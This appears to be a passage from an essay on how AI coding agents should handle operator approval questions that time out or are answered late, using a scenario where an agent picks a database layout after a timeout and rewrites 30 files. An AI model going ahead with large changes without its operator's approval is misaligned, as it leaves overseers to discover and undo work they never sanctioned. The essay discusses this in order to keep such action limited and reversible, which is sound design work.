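The argument applies only partly to agents. A business has a claim to an answer and may lose its livelihood without one, so fairness is a reason to make the authority bear the consequences of its silence. An agent has no comparable claim on its operator. The legal rule also allows exceptions where wrongly granting approval could hurt other people. At most, this supports letting an agent proceed by default when the change is easy to reverse and the operator knows about the deadline and can realistically meet it.

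### Answers that arrive too late

Suppose a coding agent asks at 11 pm whether to use database layout A or B. At 1 am the question times out, and the agent chooses A and rewrites 30 files. At 8 am the developer finds the question still on her screen and answers B. A user in Baillie's thread described much the same situation in Cursor, where the questionnaire was still open after the agent had finished, and answering it could leave the program apparently running with nothing to do.

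If the software silently discards her answer, she will believe that the project uses B. If it applies her answer, the agent may start converting files that already depend on A, including some that a colleague has since changed. She chose B for the project as it stood at 11 pm. The software should close the question when it times out, show her what the agent did, and ask whether she wants to undo it. Undoing the work has different consequences from choosing B at the start, so she may now prefer to keep A.

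An answer can also arrive in time but become outdated before the agent uses it. If the developer had chosen B at midnight but the agent didn't reach that step until 8 am, her colleague's changes might have made B a bad choice anyway. Fatmi's second check could miss this, so her approval should also expire if the files she was deciding about change before the agent acts, and the agent should then ask her again.
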